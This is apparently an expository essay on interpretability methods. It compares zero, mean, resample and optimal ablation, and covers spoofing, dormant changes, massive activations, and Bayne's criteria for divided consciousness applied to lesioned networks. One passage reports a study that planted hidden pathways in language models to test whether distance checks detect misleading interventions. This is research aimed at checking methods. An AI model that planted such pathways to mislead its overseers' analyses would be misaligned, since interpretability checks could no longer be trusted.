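The patch changes the answer to A in both cases, which appears to confirm that the added vector carries the class, but the answer alone doesn't show which unit produced it. In case 2 it comes from unit 1, which also responds to a natural A state. In case 1 it comes only from unit 3, which is inactive for all four natural states.

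As a check, Grant and colleagues moved the patched states to the nearest point between the two natural A states. The network no longer classified them as A, which the researchers take as confirmation that the divergence had caused the change. But the nearest point in both cases is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the average of the A states, which also never occurs naturally. All three units output 0 for it, so the network does not classify it as A. Mean-ablating the layer using only A inputs would therefore make the network classify every one of them as B.

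In another example from Grant and colleagues, the intervention uses only ordinary values. A network computes h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄, and its output depends on the sign of the result. On natural inputs h₁ always equals h₂, so only h₃ and h₄ affect the result. The current state is (1, 1, 1, 1), which gives 1, and the donor state is (3, 3, −1, −1), which gives −1. Copying only h₂ from the donor produces (1, 3, 1, 1), which gives −1, the same as the donor. The result changed only because h₁ and h₂ no longer cancel, though the match suggests that h₂ carried the donor's answer. Grant and colleagues think such perfect cancellation is unlikely in real models.

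### Dormant changes

An intervention can also do damage that the researcher's test does not detect, which Grant and colleagues call a dormant change. To illustrate it, they extend the three-unit network with a third class, C, and a number c that represents the context. The score for A is now the output of unit 1 plus that of unit 2 plus half that of unit 3. The score for B is always 0.25, and the score for C is the output of unit 3 plus c minus 1. The highest score wins, and A wins ties with B.

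In the patched case 1, unit 3 outputs 0.5, so A and B both score 0.25 and C scores c − 0.5. The network answers A when c is at most 0.75 and C when it is higher. In natural states unit 3 outputs 0, so C scores c − 1 and can win only when c exceeds 1.25. A researcher who tested the patch with c at 0.5 would find nothing wrong. Grant and colleagues describe the affected contexts as those between 0.75 and 1, but by their formulas the range extends to 1.25.

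Finding every dormant change would require testing every possible context, which they consider infeasible. In research on conflicting reports, an ablation may therefore pass a check on one task and still distort the answers to a different question. If a researcher attributes the two sets of answers to separate parts of the system, the distortion will look like a disagreement between those parts.

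### Distance from natural states as a warning sign

One possible safeguard is to measure how far an altered state lies from natural ones and distrust results from distant ones. Grant and colleagues propose a training objective that keeps altered states closer to natural ones, but they caution that a small divergence doesn't rule out hidden pathways. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested this safeguard by planting hidden pathways in four language models, the largest with about seven billion weights.

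Liu and Chen gave each planted unit a threshold just above the strongest input it received on any test prompt, so it stayed inactive until an intervention pushed the network beyond its usual range. The models had to choose between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet", or between "he" and "she" after a sentence about a king or queen. An intervention counted as a success if it made the model give the donor's answer. By switching off the planted pathways, they could tell exactly which successes depended on those pathways.

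Two standard measures of distance failed to identify those successes. On the pronoun task, successes that depended on a planted pathway were usually closer to natural states than genuine ones were. They were further away in only 21% to 46% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, typical-looking change to the state can switch the answer through a hidden pathway, while a genuine switch often requires a larger change.

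A better test was to hold every later neuron within its natural range and see how much of the decision disappeared. This worked well when the planted pathway drove individual neurons outside their ranges. It worked much less well when Liu and Chen spread the pathway over 128 neurons and kept each one within its own range, so that only the combination was unnatural. Comparing the combination with natural ones helped in some models, but on the pronoun task in Qwen2.5-7B no method reliably did better than guessing. Checking each neuron's marginal distribution can therefore miss an anomaly in the joint distribution.

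Hidden pathways may be rare in networks that nobody has tampered with. In the four original models, at most 0.8% of successes with standard interventions depended on neurons outside their natural ranges. The exception was a version of DAS that had to avoid the most obvious directions, for which the figure was about 30% on the "is" or "are" task in Qwen2.5-7B. The same check found 80% to 94% of the successes that depended on out-of-range planted pathways but at most 2.6% of those that depended on unusual combinations, so the low rate doesn't show that unusual combinations are rare. Liu and Chen tested only donor values and added vectors, and zero ablation might do worse.

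The DAS results suggest a risk for any method that searches for its replacement value. When hidden pathways were available and drove neurons out of range, between 81% and 100% of DAS's successes on the pronoun task relied mainly on them, because the search could use them more easily than the model's own mechanism. Optimal ablation's search might also find a hidden pathway that compensates for the missing component, but Liu and Chen did not test this.

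*Represented but misread* (2026) reports a case in which natural states combined badly in real models. The experimenters moved internal states between a base model and a further-trained version of it. In one comparison, states from the further-trained model lowered the base model's score to −0.48, although the further-trained model scored −0.04. Moving the states therefore changed the base model's score by more than the difference between the two models' scores.

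Distance can still be useful in comparing a lesion with a control. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) studied how Gemma 3 27B states its confidence in an answer. Mean ablation of the residual stream at the line break just after the answer partly disrupted these statements, while the same ablation one token later had no effect. Both ablations shifted the activations by about the same amount, which was no larger than the natural differences between trials. If a general disturbance had caused the disruption, the later ablation should have caused it too.

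Comparing an ablated state's position with the positions of natural states gives stronger evidence of whether it is off distribution than measuring how far it moved. On the circle, mean ablation moves each point by exactly 1, to the centre, where no natural state lies. Two random natural points are 1.27 apart on average, so a check that compared only the size of the shift with natural differences would not flag the ablated state.

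*reward-lens* (2026) provides a software library that automatically applies the distinction between harmless and pernicious divergence to reward models, which score other models' answers. The library flags an activation that lies more than two standard deviations from the average, after allowing for correlations. It labels the flagged activation pernicious if the patch changes the result by at least a tenth of the original difference, and harmless otherwise. The average is at distance zero, so the library would never flag mean ablation. An activation of 100 independent numbers normally lies about ten standard deviations from its average, so the default threshold would flag most natural states of that size. The size of the effect is also a poor guide to whether a divergence is pernicious, because removing information that the network needs has a large effect even when no hidden pathway is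 involved.

### Massive activations

The best-known case of damage from an unnatural value comes from *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which found that a few numbers in the residual streams of many language models are enormous. In LLaMA2-7B, at most four of the roughly 40,000 numbers in a layer's state for a short sentence were this large, and the largest was about 10,000 times the typical size. These massive activations always appeared in the same two dimensions of the stream, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break.

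The massive activations also hardly varied. Over 100 texts, the largest averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, so zero is about 18 standard deviations from its mean. Sun and colleagues overwrote the massive activations in the layer where they first appeared, once with zeros and once with their averages, and let the rest of the model run as normal. They then measured accuracy on five sets of questions and perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between.

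| Model | Massive activations | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | Original | 5.47 | 68.95% |
| LLaMA2-7B | Set to zero | Infinite | 36.75% |
| LLaMA2-7B | Set to mean | 5.47 | 68.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Original | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Set to zero | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Set to mean | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Because substituting the averages did no harm, the collapse must have come from losing the constant part of the activations rather than information about the individual text. Sun and colleagues concluded that the massive activations work as fixed biases, constants that the network adds regardless of input. As a control, they zeroed the same number of typical-sized activations and found no loss of performance. This rules out the number of zeros as the cause, but it is a weak test of whether the size of the disturbance matters, since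 zeroing a value of 0.2 changes very little.

Later work showed that the collapse is not universal. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the test on a wider range of models. These are some of their perplexities on Wikipedia text:

| Model | Original | Set to zero | Set to mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 6.40 | 2.76 × 10²⁴ | 6.40 |
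| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 2.62 × 10⁷ | 4.99 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 | 4.91 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |

Zero ablation severely damaged some models and did almost no harm to others, and Owen and colleagues found no clear way to predict which. A value far outside a component's natural range can therefore do little damage, as the idea of harmless divergence suggests.

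*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) explains how massive activations act as constants. They dominate the length of a token's vector, so the rescaling before each attention layer shrinks the vector's other components. The layer then receives almost the same vector for that token on every input, and many heads attend to the token by default. Setting the massive activations to zero removes this nearly constant vector.

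The same researchers trained seven-billion-parameter models from scratch with different forms of rescaling. The largest activation reached 3,818 in the standard design but only 92 in one alternative, while perplexity was nearly the same, at 10.1 and 10.0. Language models can evidently work without massive activations, so the collapse in LLaMA2 happened because that network had come to rely on them in training.

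In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a network could adapt to losing this fixed input. In Qwen3-4B, they zeroed dimensions of the attention layers' input from the token with the massive activations, starting with those that the rescaling amplifies most. Zeroing 70% of the dimensions did no harm, but zeroing all of them lowered the average score on five benchmarks from 64.43 to 37.89. When they fine-tuned the model with all those dimensions already at zero, it scored 62.24.

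Training the network with zeros therefore removed most of the damage. Some of the recovery may have come from learning to get the same information elsewhere, so the experiment does not prove that the whole loss occurred because the zeros were unfamiliar. But the fine-tuned model did almost as well with the same zeros in place, so the score of 37.89 greatly overstated how much the network depended on that input.

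## How much measured damage comes from the replacement value

The fine-tuning experiment on Qwen3-4B showed that a network can recover most of its ability while the zeros stay in place, but fine-tuning changes the network. Li and Janson try to separate the loss of information from the harm done by the replacement value without retraining. They ask how well the network could have performed a task, at best, without the component. If two replacement values carry no information about the input and one does more harm, the extra harm can't come from losing the component, because both runs have lost it.

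### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson distinguish deletion, which is damage from removing information, from spoofing, which is damage from inserting false or inconsistent information. Spoofing takes two forms. The replacement value may lead the network to process the input as if it were a different one, or it may conflict with information from other components, so that the network processes the input in a way it never did in training. In the second case, they write, the conflict "could cause later activations to become incoherent". The network was not trained to turn such activations into sensible outputs.

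They illustrate the first form with a classifier that has two possible inputs, x and x′, and uses a single component to tell them apart. If the component's information disappears, the network should give each class a probability of 50%. If the component instead supplies its output for x′ when the input is x, the network assigns a high probability to the wrong class.

Li and Janson measure damage with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities and rises steeply when the ablated network gives a low probability to an answer that the intact network favoured. Suppose the intact classifier chooses between two classes and gives the right one 99%. If the ablated classifier hedges by giving each class 50%, the divergence is 0.64. If a swapped value makes it give the wrong class 99%, the divergence is 4.50. Resample ablation draws the matching input half the time, which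 does no damage, so its expected damage is 2.25. That is about three and a half times the damage from hedging, and spoofing accounts for all of the excess.

Accuracy would not reveal this difference, because both networks are right half the time. The hedging network has to guess, and the resampled network is right only when the donor matches.

The example also shows that spoofing differs from being off distribution. The swapped value gives the classifier wrong information about the input even if it leaves the classifier in exactly the state that x′ normally produces. And a value that never occurs naturally causes no spoofing if later components respond to it as they would to the original.

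### Why no total ablation does less damage than the optimal one

Li and Janson prove that optimal ablation has the lowest expected damage of any total ablation. Let R be the replacement value in some total ablation, so that it is independent of the input X. Let g(a) be the average damage when the replacement value is always a:

g(a) = E[L(M(X, a), M(X))]

The proof has five steps:

1. The expected damage of the ablation is an average over inputs and replacement values, E[L(M(X, R), M(X))].
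2. Sort the runs by the value that R took. Because R is independent of X, the runs with R = a contain the same mix of inputs as all the others, so their average damage is g(a).
3. The total expected damage is the average of these group averages, E[g(R)].
4. The optimal constant c is the value that makes g smallest, so g(c) ≤ g(a) for every a.
5. An average can't be lower than the smallest value in it, so g(c) ≤ E[g(R)].

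For example, when the component that outputs 9 or 11 feeds the reader that subtracts 10, g(9) and g(11) are both 2, so resampling, which mixes them, also gives a loss of 2. Replacing the output with the constant 10 gives a loss of 1, and replacing it with the constant 0 gives a loss of 101.

Step 2 fails for partial ablations. In counterfactual ablation, the inputs that receive a particular replacement value are a special group, and the value may help the network with those inputs. We therefore cannot tell from the theorem whether optimal or counterfactual ablation does less harm. The theorem also applies to the true minimum, but in practice researchers have only the best constant their search found.

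Li and Janson conclude that if the theorem holds and no total ablation leaves any information behind, any damage beyond that of optimal ablation must be spoofing. Comparing another ablation method with optimal ablation then measures how much of that method's damage is spoofing.

### The figures for GPT-2

They tested the smallest GPT-2 on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". They ablated each attention head and feed-forward layer separately, using six methods. Counterfactual ablation took its values from the same sentence with different names. The third column gives the damage from optimal ablation as a percentage of the damage from each method, for the median component. The last column gives the correlation between each method's ranking of the components and the ranking from counterfactual ablation.

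| Ablation | Average damage | Optimal damage as a share of this method's | Agreement with counterfactual ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Mean over edited sentences | 0.0412 | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

Li and Janson estimated that, for the median component, spoofing made up at least 89% of the damage from zero ablation, 67% from mean ablation and 82% from resample ablation. On average across components, zero ablation did about 17 times as much damage as optimal ablation.

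Zero ablation also changed which components looked important, since its ranking agreed only moderately with the counterfactual one. Li and Janson treat the counterfactual ranking as the best earlier guide to the effect of deleting a component, because the edited sentence keeps most of its words and so inserts little that conflicts with the rest. But the guide is imperfect, because for some components even a carefully edited sentence did far more damage than optimal ablation. The two methods did nearly the same damage for the median component, but the counterfactual average was more than eight times as high.

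The damage from resampling depended heavily on how similar the inputs were. All the prompts in the task about years follow one template, so a donor differs from the current input only in its subject and year, and resampling did relatively little damage. The sentences about John and Mary follow several templates, so a donor may have a different word at almost every position, and the damage was relatively high. Li and Janson attribute the higher damage to these mismatched words, most of which are irrelevant to the task.

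### The case for resampling

*Causal scrubbing* recommends resampling for a different purpose, to test the claim that a component doesn't matter. If the claim is true, the network should perform equally well when the component's output is replaced with its output on another input. Harm from a misleading value is then evidence against the claim, because it shows that the network uses the component's output.

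The appendix gives three arguments against replacing outputs with zeros or means. The first is that these values take the network off distribution in an unprincipled way. The average of a component's outputs may fall where no actual output lies, like the centre of the circle in the earlier example, and the network may then perform better or worse than it should.

Second, the effect on measured performance can be arbitrary. For example, a network that estimates quantities might have a component that is irrelevant to the inputs under study. The component never naturally outputs its average, so training has not determined how the network responds to that value. If replacing the component's output with its average happens to raise the estimates by 2, the error grows from 3 to 5 on inputs where the network guesses too high, and the irrelevant component looks useful. On inputs where the network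 guesses 3 too low, the error shrinks to 1, and removing the component looks like an improvement. Resampling avoids both mistakes because the component only supplies values that the network already handles.

This argument is weaker against optimal ablation. Li and Janson compare the ablated network's outputs with the intact network's rather than with the correct answers, so a shift of 2 counts as damage in both cases, and the search would favor a constant that doesn't cause the shift.

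The third argument is that replacing a module's output with a constant removes variation the network may depend on. Its main example is the network trained with dropout, described earlier. When the second module outputs zeros, the network's backup takes over, which makes that module look idle.

Optimal ablation makes this problem worse. It uses the replacement value that does the least harm, and a value that switches on the backup does very little harm. The second module would therefore appear to contribute almost nothing. This result correctly answers Li and Janson's question about how well the network could do without the module, but it wrongly suggests that the network wasn't using it.

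Li and Janson accept that their method may bring in mechanisms the network didn't previously use for a task. They think a network is unlikely to have many such mechanisms when the task is complex, because the redundancy would waste capacity. However, self-repair, in which later components partly make up for an ablated one, is a known complication in ordinary language models, so the example can't be dismissed as a peculiarity of dropout.

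### What the least damage leaves open

The optimal constant can lie far outside a component's natural range. Suppose the reader that subtracts 10 can also get the same information from a second component, but does so only when the first component's output exceeds 20, which never happens in the intact network. The measured damage from mean ablation is still 1, but any constant above 20 causes no damage because the reader then uses the second component. The optimal constant is therefore one that activates a pathway the intact network never uses.

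A search that starts from the mean would probably miss this solution, because small steps away from 10 in either direction increase the damage. But it would avoid the solution only by luck, and in a real network with thousands of dimensions, nobody can see where the search has gone.

A constant within the natural range can still produce an unnatural state. Li and Janson note that a neuron's value can usually be recovered almost exactly from the other neurons in its layer, so nearly any replacement, including their own, creates a combination of values that has almost no chance of occurring. They claim only that the optimal constant gives later components as little misleading information as possible, for example by indicating that the component detected nothing relevant or by being a compromise between the values for many inputs.

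Sometimes no neutral value exists. If a component always conveys strong and exact information, every constant implies something specific about the input, so the optimal figure still includes some spoofing and can overstate the effect of deletion. It can also understate that effect if the constant activates a backup. The percentages for GPT-2 are therefore estimates with errors in both directions, though backups alone can't easily explain a gap as wide as the one between 0.0035 and 0.0584.

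Resampling has the opposite weakness, because each donor pushes the network towards a particular wrong answer. If the donor sentence is about Charlie and David, a resampled head may pass later components a signal that the missing name is Charlie. Averaging over many donors gives a more reliable result, but each run still contains its own wrong information, so the average doesn't show how the network behaves when the information is missing.

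The appendix builds this into its scale for judging explanations, where zero is the loss when the network's answers are shuffled among the inputs. This is worse than the loss from a calibrated guess. The stated reason is that the scale is meant to help explain why the network makes its guesses. A confident wrong answer is a fair baseline for that purpose, but it's much too pessimistic for estimating what a lesioned system can still do. If the question is whether damage has divided a system, a method that inserts a second, conflicting account of the input can produce spoofed reports of the kind under investigation.

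### Conclusions that changed with the method

The choice of ablation changed how good handmade circuits looked. A circuit is a small set of connections proposed as the mechanism behind a behaviour. Li and Janson took the circuits that earlier researchers had worked out by hand for the name task and the year task, ablated everything outside them, and compared the damage with that from circuits found by an automated search. With mean, resample and counterfactual ablation, the search found circuits with fewer connections and 84% to 85% less damage on the name task, and 70% to 84% less on the year task, which made the handmade circuits look poor. They looked close to the best available under optimal ablation, where the best circuits of the same size had only 29% less damage on the name task and 42% less on the year task.

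Li and Janson take this as further evidence of spoofing, since the handmade circuits came from a detailed study of the model and arguably contain the right parts. That reasoning depends on the earlier researchers being right, which is part of what the comparison was supposed to test. Optimal ablation also has an advantage over the other methods, because the search adjusts the constants together with the circuit. Li and Janson limited this advantage by using one constant for each component, since a separate constant for each connection might have added to the network's computing capacity.

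The method also affected where GPT-2-XL appeared to recall facts. Li and Janson gave it prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of" and overwrote the vectors for the subject. They then restored the original output of a few layers at a time and measured how much of the right answer's lost probability returned. With Gaussian noise, which earlier work had used, restoring five attention layers at the last token recovered at most 20.2%. With an optimal constant, restoring layers 30 to 34 recovered 42.6%. For groups centred on layers 15 to 23, the average recovery was 7.0% with noise and 1.7% with the constant. The effects were therefore concentrated in fewer layers with the constant than with noise.

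The constant was fitted to make the restored network perform as well as possible. This fitting may have raised the highest figures, but it can't explain why the figures for the middle layers fell.

An older comparison found large differences between some methods and small ones between others. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, also divided the damage from ablation into lost information and the "noise" of unnatural values. They proposed peak ablation, which sets each neuron to its most common value. To test it, they ablated randomly chosen neurons in the attention layers of four models, in steps of 10%. These are the accuracies of three of the models, two for text and one (ViT) for images, with half the neurons ablated:

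| Ablation | Mistral-7B | RoBERTa | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.05% | 73.04% | 80.32% |
| Peak | 51.30% | 52.55% | 47.72% |
| Mean | 49.71% | 51.10% | 48.65% |
| Zero | 48.03% | 48.69% | 48.65% |
| Resample, from random characters or pixels | 27.01% | 18.57% | 39.29% |

Most of these neurons have values distributed symmetrically around zero, so the peak, the mean and zero are often nearly equal. This explains why the first three methods did similar damage. The poor results for resampling are weak evidence about the version that *Causal scrubbing* recommends, which takes its donors from the same task as the input. Pochinkov and colleagues instead used random characters, random tokens, model-written text or random pixels.

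The order partly reversed when 90% of RoBERTa's neurons were ablated. Resampling from random tokens then gave a loss of 11.32, compared with 12.99 for zeros and 13.53 for peaks. This may be because nearly all the values then come from one donor, so they are at least consistent with each other.

Peak ablation sets each neuron to a value it often has, but the combination of values can still be impossible. For example, if a point is equally likely to be anywhere on a circle of radius 1, each coordinate is most often close to 1 or −1. Setting both coordinates to a peak gives a point such as (1, 1), which is outside the circle, about 1.41 from the centre.

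### Conclusions that held

Two studies from 2026 repeated their main comparisons with a second replacement value and reached the same conclusions. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions, from five models with up to four billion weights. They chose the parts with EAP-IG and RelP, two methods that estimate how much each part affects the answer without ablating it. They built one set of circuits from attention heads and whole feed-forward layers and another from single neurons.

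The researchers ablated the circuits first with zeros, then with average activations over altered versions of the task's inputs. In the table, necessity is how much more accuracy the model loses when a circuit is ablated than when a random set of similar parts is, divided by the intact model's accuracy. Specificity is how many more percentage points of accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is ablated than when another task's circuit is.

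| Circuit parts and scoring method | Necessity: zero | Necessity: mean | Specificity: zero | Specificity: mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and layers, EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Heads and layers, RelP | 0.11 | 0.14 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 0.49 | 0.49 | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons, RelP | 0.50 | 0.45 | 26.8 | 30.7 |

Accuracy losses under zero and mean ablation correlated at 0.97 for heads and layers, and at 0.86 and 0.80 for neurons. Individual results could still differ considerably between the two methods. In Llama-3.2-3B, for example, the specificity of the EAP-IG neuron circuits was 19.9 points with zero ablation and 32.2 with mean ablation.

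Ablating the heads and layers chosen for one task harmed unrelated tasks about as much whether the replacement values were zeros or means. Li and Subramani found that the circuits for different tasks shared many feed-forward layers. General damage can therefore come from removing parts that every task needs, and is not always an artefact of zero ablation.

*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* also reports that zero and mean ablation of the five mathematics heads in Llama-3.1-8B caused similar losses on school mathematics problems. Zero ablation lowered simple arithmetic scores by 60.2 points and mean ablation by 55.4, and each lowered general language scores by 1.0. Zeroing five random heads lowered the school mathematics score by only about 6 points and changed the arithmetic score by less than one, so zeroing five heads was evidently not enough by itself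 to cause the large losses.

A third study, *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026), supports this result with a different replacement value. Its method learns to rank a network's parts by importance, keeps the highest-ranked parts, and gives all the others their activations from a paired counterfactual input. For several arithmetic tasks in Llama-3.1-8B, it gave high ranks to head 13 in layer 15 and head 21 in layer 16. Zeroing these two heads accounted for most of the lost mathematics score in the compressed-sensing study, a drop of 35%. The two studies used different search methods, model versions and replacement values, so their agreement is good evidence that these heads matter for arithmetic.

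Natural replacement values can still distort a measurement. Arora and colleagues scored their method on a public benchmark where the intact network counts as 1 and the network with every part replaced counts as 0. Their method averaged 5.6 and the runner-up 1.95. Since an exact copy of the network's behaviour would score about 1, many of the partly ablated networks must have favoured the right answer more strongly than the intact network did. This could happen if some component normally suppresses the leading answer. If its activation were replaced with the one from the counterfactual input, it would suppress the wrong answer instead, and this spoofing would raise the score.

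Zero and mean ablation can agree because they share most of their spoofing, so their agreement in these studies is limited evidence that either measures damage correctly. In Li and Janson's figures for GPT-2, the two differed by a factor of only 1.4 on average, but both did more than ten times the damage of optimal ablation. The 2026 comparisons also measured accuracy, which can be the same whether a network is hedging or confidently wrong, as the two-class example showed. These comparisons are strong evidence about which parts matter more than others, but weaker evidence about how much damage removing one does.

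### Breakdowns measured only with zeros

Some of the most striking breakdowns lack even this comparison. The compressed-sensing study found a few "universal" heads whose removal harmed many abilities. Zeroing one second-layer head in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads, lowered mathematics scores by 81.3 points, programming scores by 63.4 and general scores by 37.9. The model often repeated one sentence of its reasoning. When asked to write various programs, it kept returning the same function for testing whether a number is prime. In another programming test, it printed strings of punctuation marks.

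The researchers suggest that universal heads support functions that all coherent language needs. But they compared zero ablation with mean ablation on the mathematics heads, not on the universal ones. A head in an early layer might supply a large constant on which all later computation depends, as the massive activations do in LLaMA2-7B. Replacing its output with zeros would then cause a collapse that replacing it with the mean would not. Repeating the ablation with the head's mean output would help distinguish the two explanations.

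The same doubt applies to an experiment by Park and colleagues on two reasoning models of different sizes. They zeroed five to ten heads from each model's circuit for trivia questions, then tested the models on mathematics and science. The model with 1.5 billion weights scored zero on all four tests, whereas its intact scores had ranged from 18.6 to 66.2. The model with seven billion weights improved on two mathematics competitions, from 40.0 to 50.0 and from 43.3 to 50.0, and fell by less than three points on the other two tests. A score of zero on every test looks more like a general breakdown than the loss of one ability, but the scores alone can't show whether the smaller model needed the information the heads' outputs carried about each question or only the constant they normally supply.

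## What would count as a clean disconnection

If a lesioned model scores zero on every test, the lesion has done more than break a connection. Most lesions have milder and more confusing effects, where some answers stay correct, some become wrong, and some contradict each other. To classify such a case, a researcher needs to know in advance what a clean disconnection would look like. Philosophers have worked on the same question for patients whose behaviour suggests a divided mind.

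### Bayne's two-part argument

In *How to Evaluate the Unity Thesis*, the philosopher Bayne asks what would refute the unity thesis, the claim that a conscious subject has a single total state of consciousness at any time. He means phenomenal unity. *The Unity of Consciousness*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines two conscious states as phenomenally unified when being in both at once feels like something to the subject, as when someone sees a line of protesters while hearing a song.

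Bayne holds that there is really only one kind of argument against the thesis, a counter-example in two parts. The positive part shows that a subject has two conscious states, and the negative part shows that those states are not phenomenally unified.

Many researchers accept only a subject's own reports as evidence for the positive part. Bayne thinks intentional action can be evidence too. In one series of experiments, researchers trained rhesus monkeys to press bars in response to different images, then showed each eye a different image. In this situation, people's experience switches between the two images, and the monkeys responded much as people do. Bayne takes the bar presses as very good evidence of experience, although he doubts the monkeys were reporting anything.

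He finds the evidence weaker when information influences only a few kinds of response. He cites an experiment on three people with blindsight, who deny seeing anything in part of their visual field after damage to the visual cortex. With practice they detected flashes of light there by blinking or pressing a key, but their spoken answers stayed at chance. Information with such a narrow influence may belong to a mechanism inside the person rather than to the person's own experience.

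Nobody has an agreed way to establish the positive part for an AI system, so lesion experiments bear mainly on the negative part.

### Two principles

Bayne offers two principles that connect phenomenal unity with behaviour. The Representational Integration Principle concerns whether a subject can put the contents of two experiences together. Someone who sees "cob" and "web" in a unified experience, and who knows the word, can normally see "cobweb". An argument based on this principle has four premises:

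1. The subject has two experiences, e1 and e2, at the same time.
2. The subject cannot integrate their contents.
3. If e1 and e2 were phenomenally unified, then, other things being equal, the subject could integrate their contents.
4. Other things are equal.

It follows that e1 and e2 are not phenomenally unified.

A consuming system is a process, such as speech, memory or the control of movement, that uses an experience's content. According to the Conjoint Accessibility Principle, if two simultaneous experiences are phenomenally unified, then, other things being equal, the same consuming systems have access to both. The argument keeps premises 1 and 4. Premise 2 becomes the claim that different consuming systems have access to e1 and e2, and the new principle replaces premise 3.

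Failures of access are usually partial. Suppose a subject has five consuming systems. The first four can use experience e1, and the last four can use experience e2. Three systems can therefore use both, which suggests that the experiences are unified, but the other two can use only one each, which suggests that they are not. Bayne doubts that phenomenal unity comes in degrees, so he treats the amount of shared access as a measure of how strong the evidence for unity is, rather than as a sign that e1 and e2 are partly unified.

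### When other things are not equal

The argument depends heavily on premise 4, and Bayne allows several exceptions to it. A subject may lack the ability to integrate the contents. People with prosopagnosia, who cannot recognise faces, fail to combine the features of a face however unified their experience is. Others have the ability but sometimes cannot use it, perhaps because an experience is too brief or they cannot attend to it. The corresponding precaution for a network is to check that the intact model can combine the two items.

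Processing bottlenecks can also block access. When two stimuli in quick succession need different responses, the first response almost always delays the second. A complex experience may likewise contain too much for some system that uses it to take in, so Bayne trusts the argument most when the two experiences are about the same size. He also prefers experiences with the same format, since a conceptual state may guide reasoning but not fine movements, while a non-conceptual state may do the reverse. A network that can select the cup in a picture but not name it might have a fault in turning visual information into words, without being divided into two subjects.

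It can also be hard to tell how many consuming systems there are. A hand movement may be an attempt to grasp something or to communicate, and some patients can grasp a damaged limb but not point to it when asked where the damage is. Conversely, one system can produce speech, button presses and eye movements. If a language model describes a picture in one test and picks a lettered option in another, the same machinery may produce both answers, since both are text.

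The way a researcher asks a question can change the state being studied. Bayne describes a patient who marked the middle of a line too far to the right when he used his right hand, as if unaware of the left half, but not when he used his left hand. Two tests may therefore seem to reveal two simultaneous experiences when the subject never had both at once. Transformers partly avoid this problem. If the question comes after the item, the activations for the item's tokens are the same whatever the question is, because attention in most language models covers only the current and earlier tokens. A researcher can run the model on the item once and then ask both questions from the same starting point, although everything computed after that point may still differ.

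The last exception concerns how a mind is organised. In what Bayne calls an imperial model, all conscious contents reach a centre that makes them available to the same systems that use them. In a federal model, separate circuits handle different kinds of content, and a failure to share information between two states counts against unity only if both belong to the same circuit. Bayne thinks human consciousness is probably at least partly federal. A transformer's residual stream looks like an imperial centre, since every later component can read from it. But components pick out different information, so a researcher would have to establish which ones can use both states.

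### Is an ablated network in an unusual state?

Bayne urges special caution outside ordinary attentive wakefulness, because in other background states of consciousness, such as sleep, a subject may fail to integrate experiences that are nevertheless unified. The same caution could apply to an ablated network, since the replacement values may push it into states that training never prepared it for. It might then fail to combine two items because its mechanisms for combining anything have stopped working.

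Sleep is an imperfect comparison because it affects the whole brain, while an ablation may leave most of a network undisturbed. Researchers can test whether it does. Suppose that cutting the connection between parts A and B leaves the system unable to combine an item in A with an item in B. The researcher can then give both items to A. If A combines them as well as it did before the lesion, an unusual background state is a poor explanation for the failure across the cut. If A also fails, premise 4 is in doubt and the experiment provides little evidence about unity.

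Even a complete anatomical cut can leave one of the separated parts working abnormally. *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex* reports on ten children whose surgeons disconnected a large part of the cortex to treat epilepsy. The researchers recorded the brain's electrical activity while the children were awake, before and after the operation. Afterwards, the isolated cortex produced large slow waves like those of deep sleep, while the cortex on the other side showed the pattern of wakefulness.

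Surgeons cut the isolated cortex's connections to deeper brain structures as well as to the other hemisphere. An ablation can similarly remove too much if the route it cuts also supplies a constant that the receiving part needs. The massive activations in LLaMA2-7B supply such a constant.

### Three measurable conditions

Suppose a network has two parts, A and B, each with a reader, the machinery that produces that part's answers to questions. On every trial, each part receives its own picture, which is equally likely to show a cup or a ball, independently of the other picture. The researcher asks each reader about both pictures. A reader's answers can depend on the other part's picture only if information crosses between the parts.

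The lesion is a clean disconnection if it meets three conditions:

- **Competence:** each reader is as accurate about its own item as it was before the lesion.
- **No crossing:** nothing in either part depends on the other part's current item.
- **Ordinary states:** the states inside each part, including combinations of its own components' values, occur about as often as they did in the intact network.

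The invented figures below show the patterns to expect. The last column gives the accuracy of a reader that judges each picture separately and then decides whether the two match, assuming its errors on the two pictures are independent.

| Network | Own item | Other's item | Same or different |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Cut | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Degraded | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.58 |

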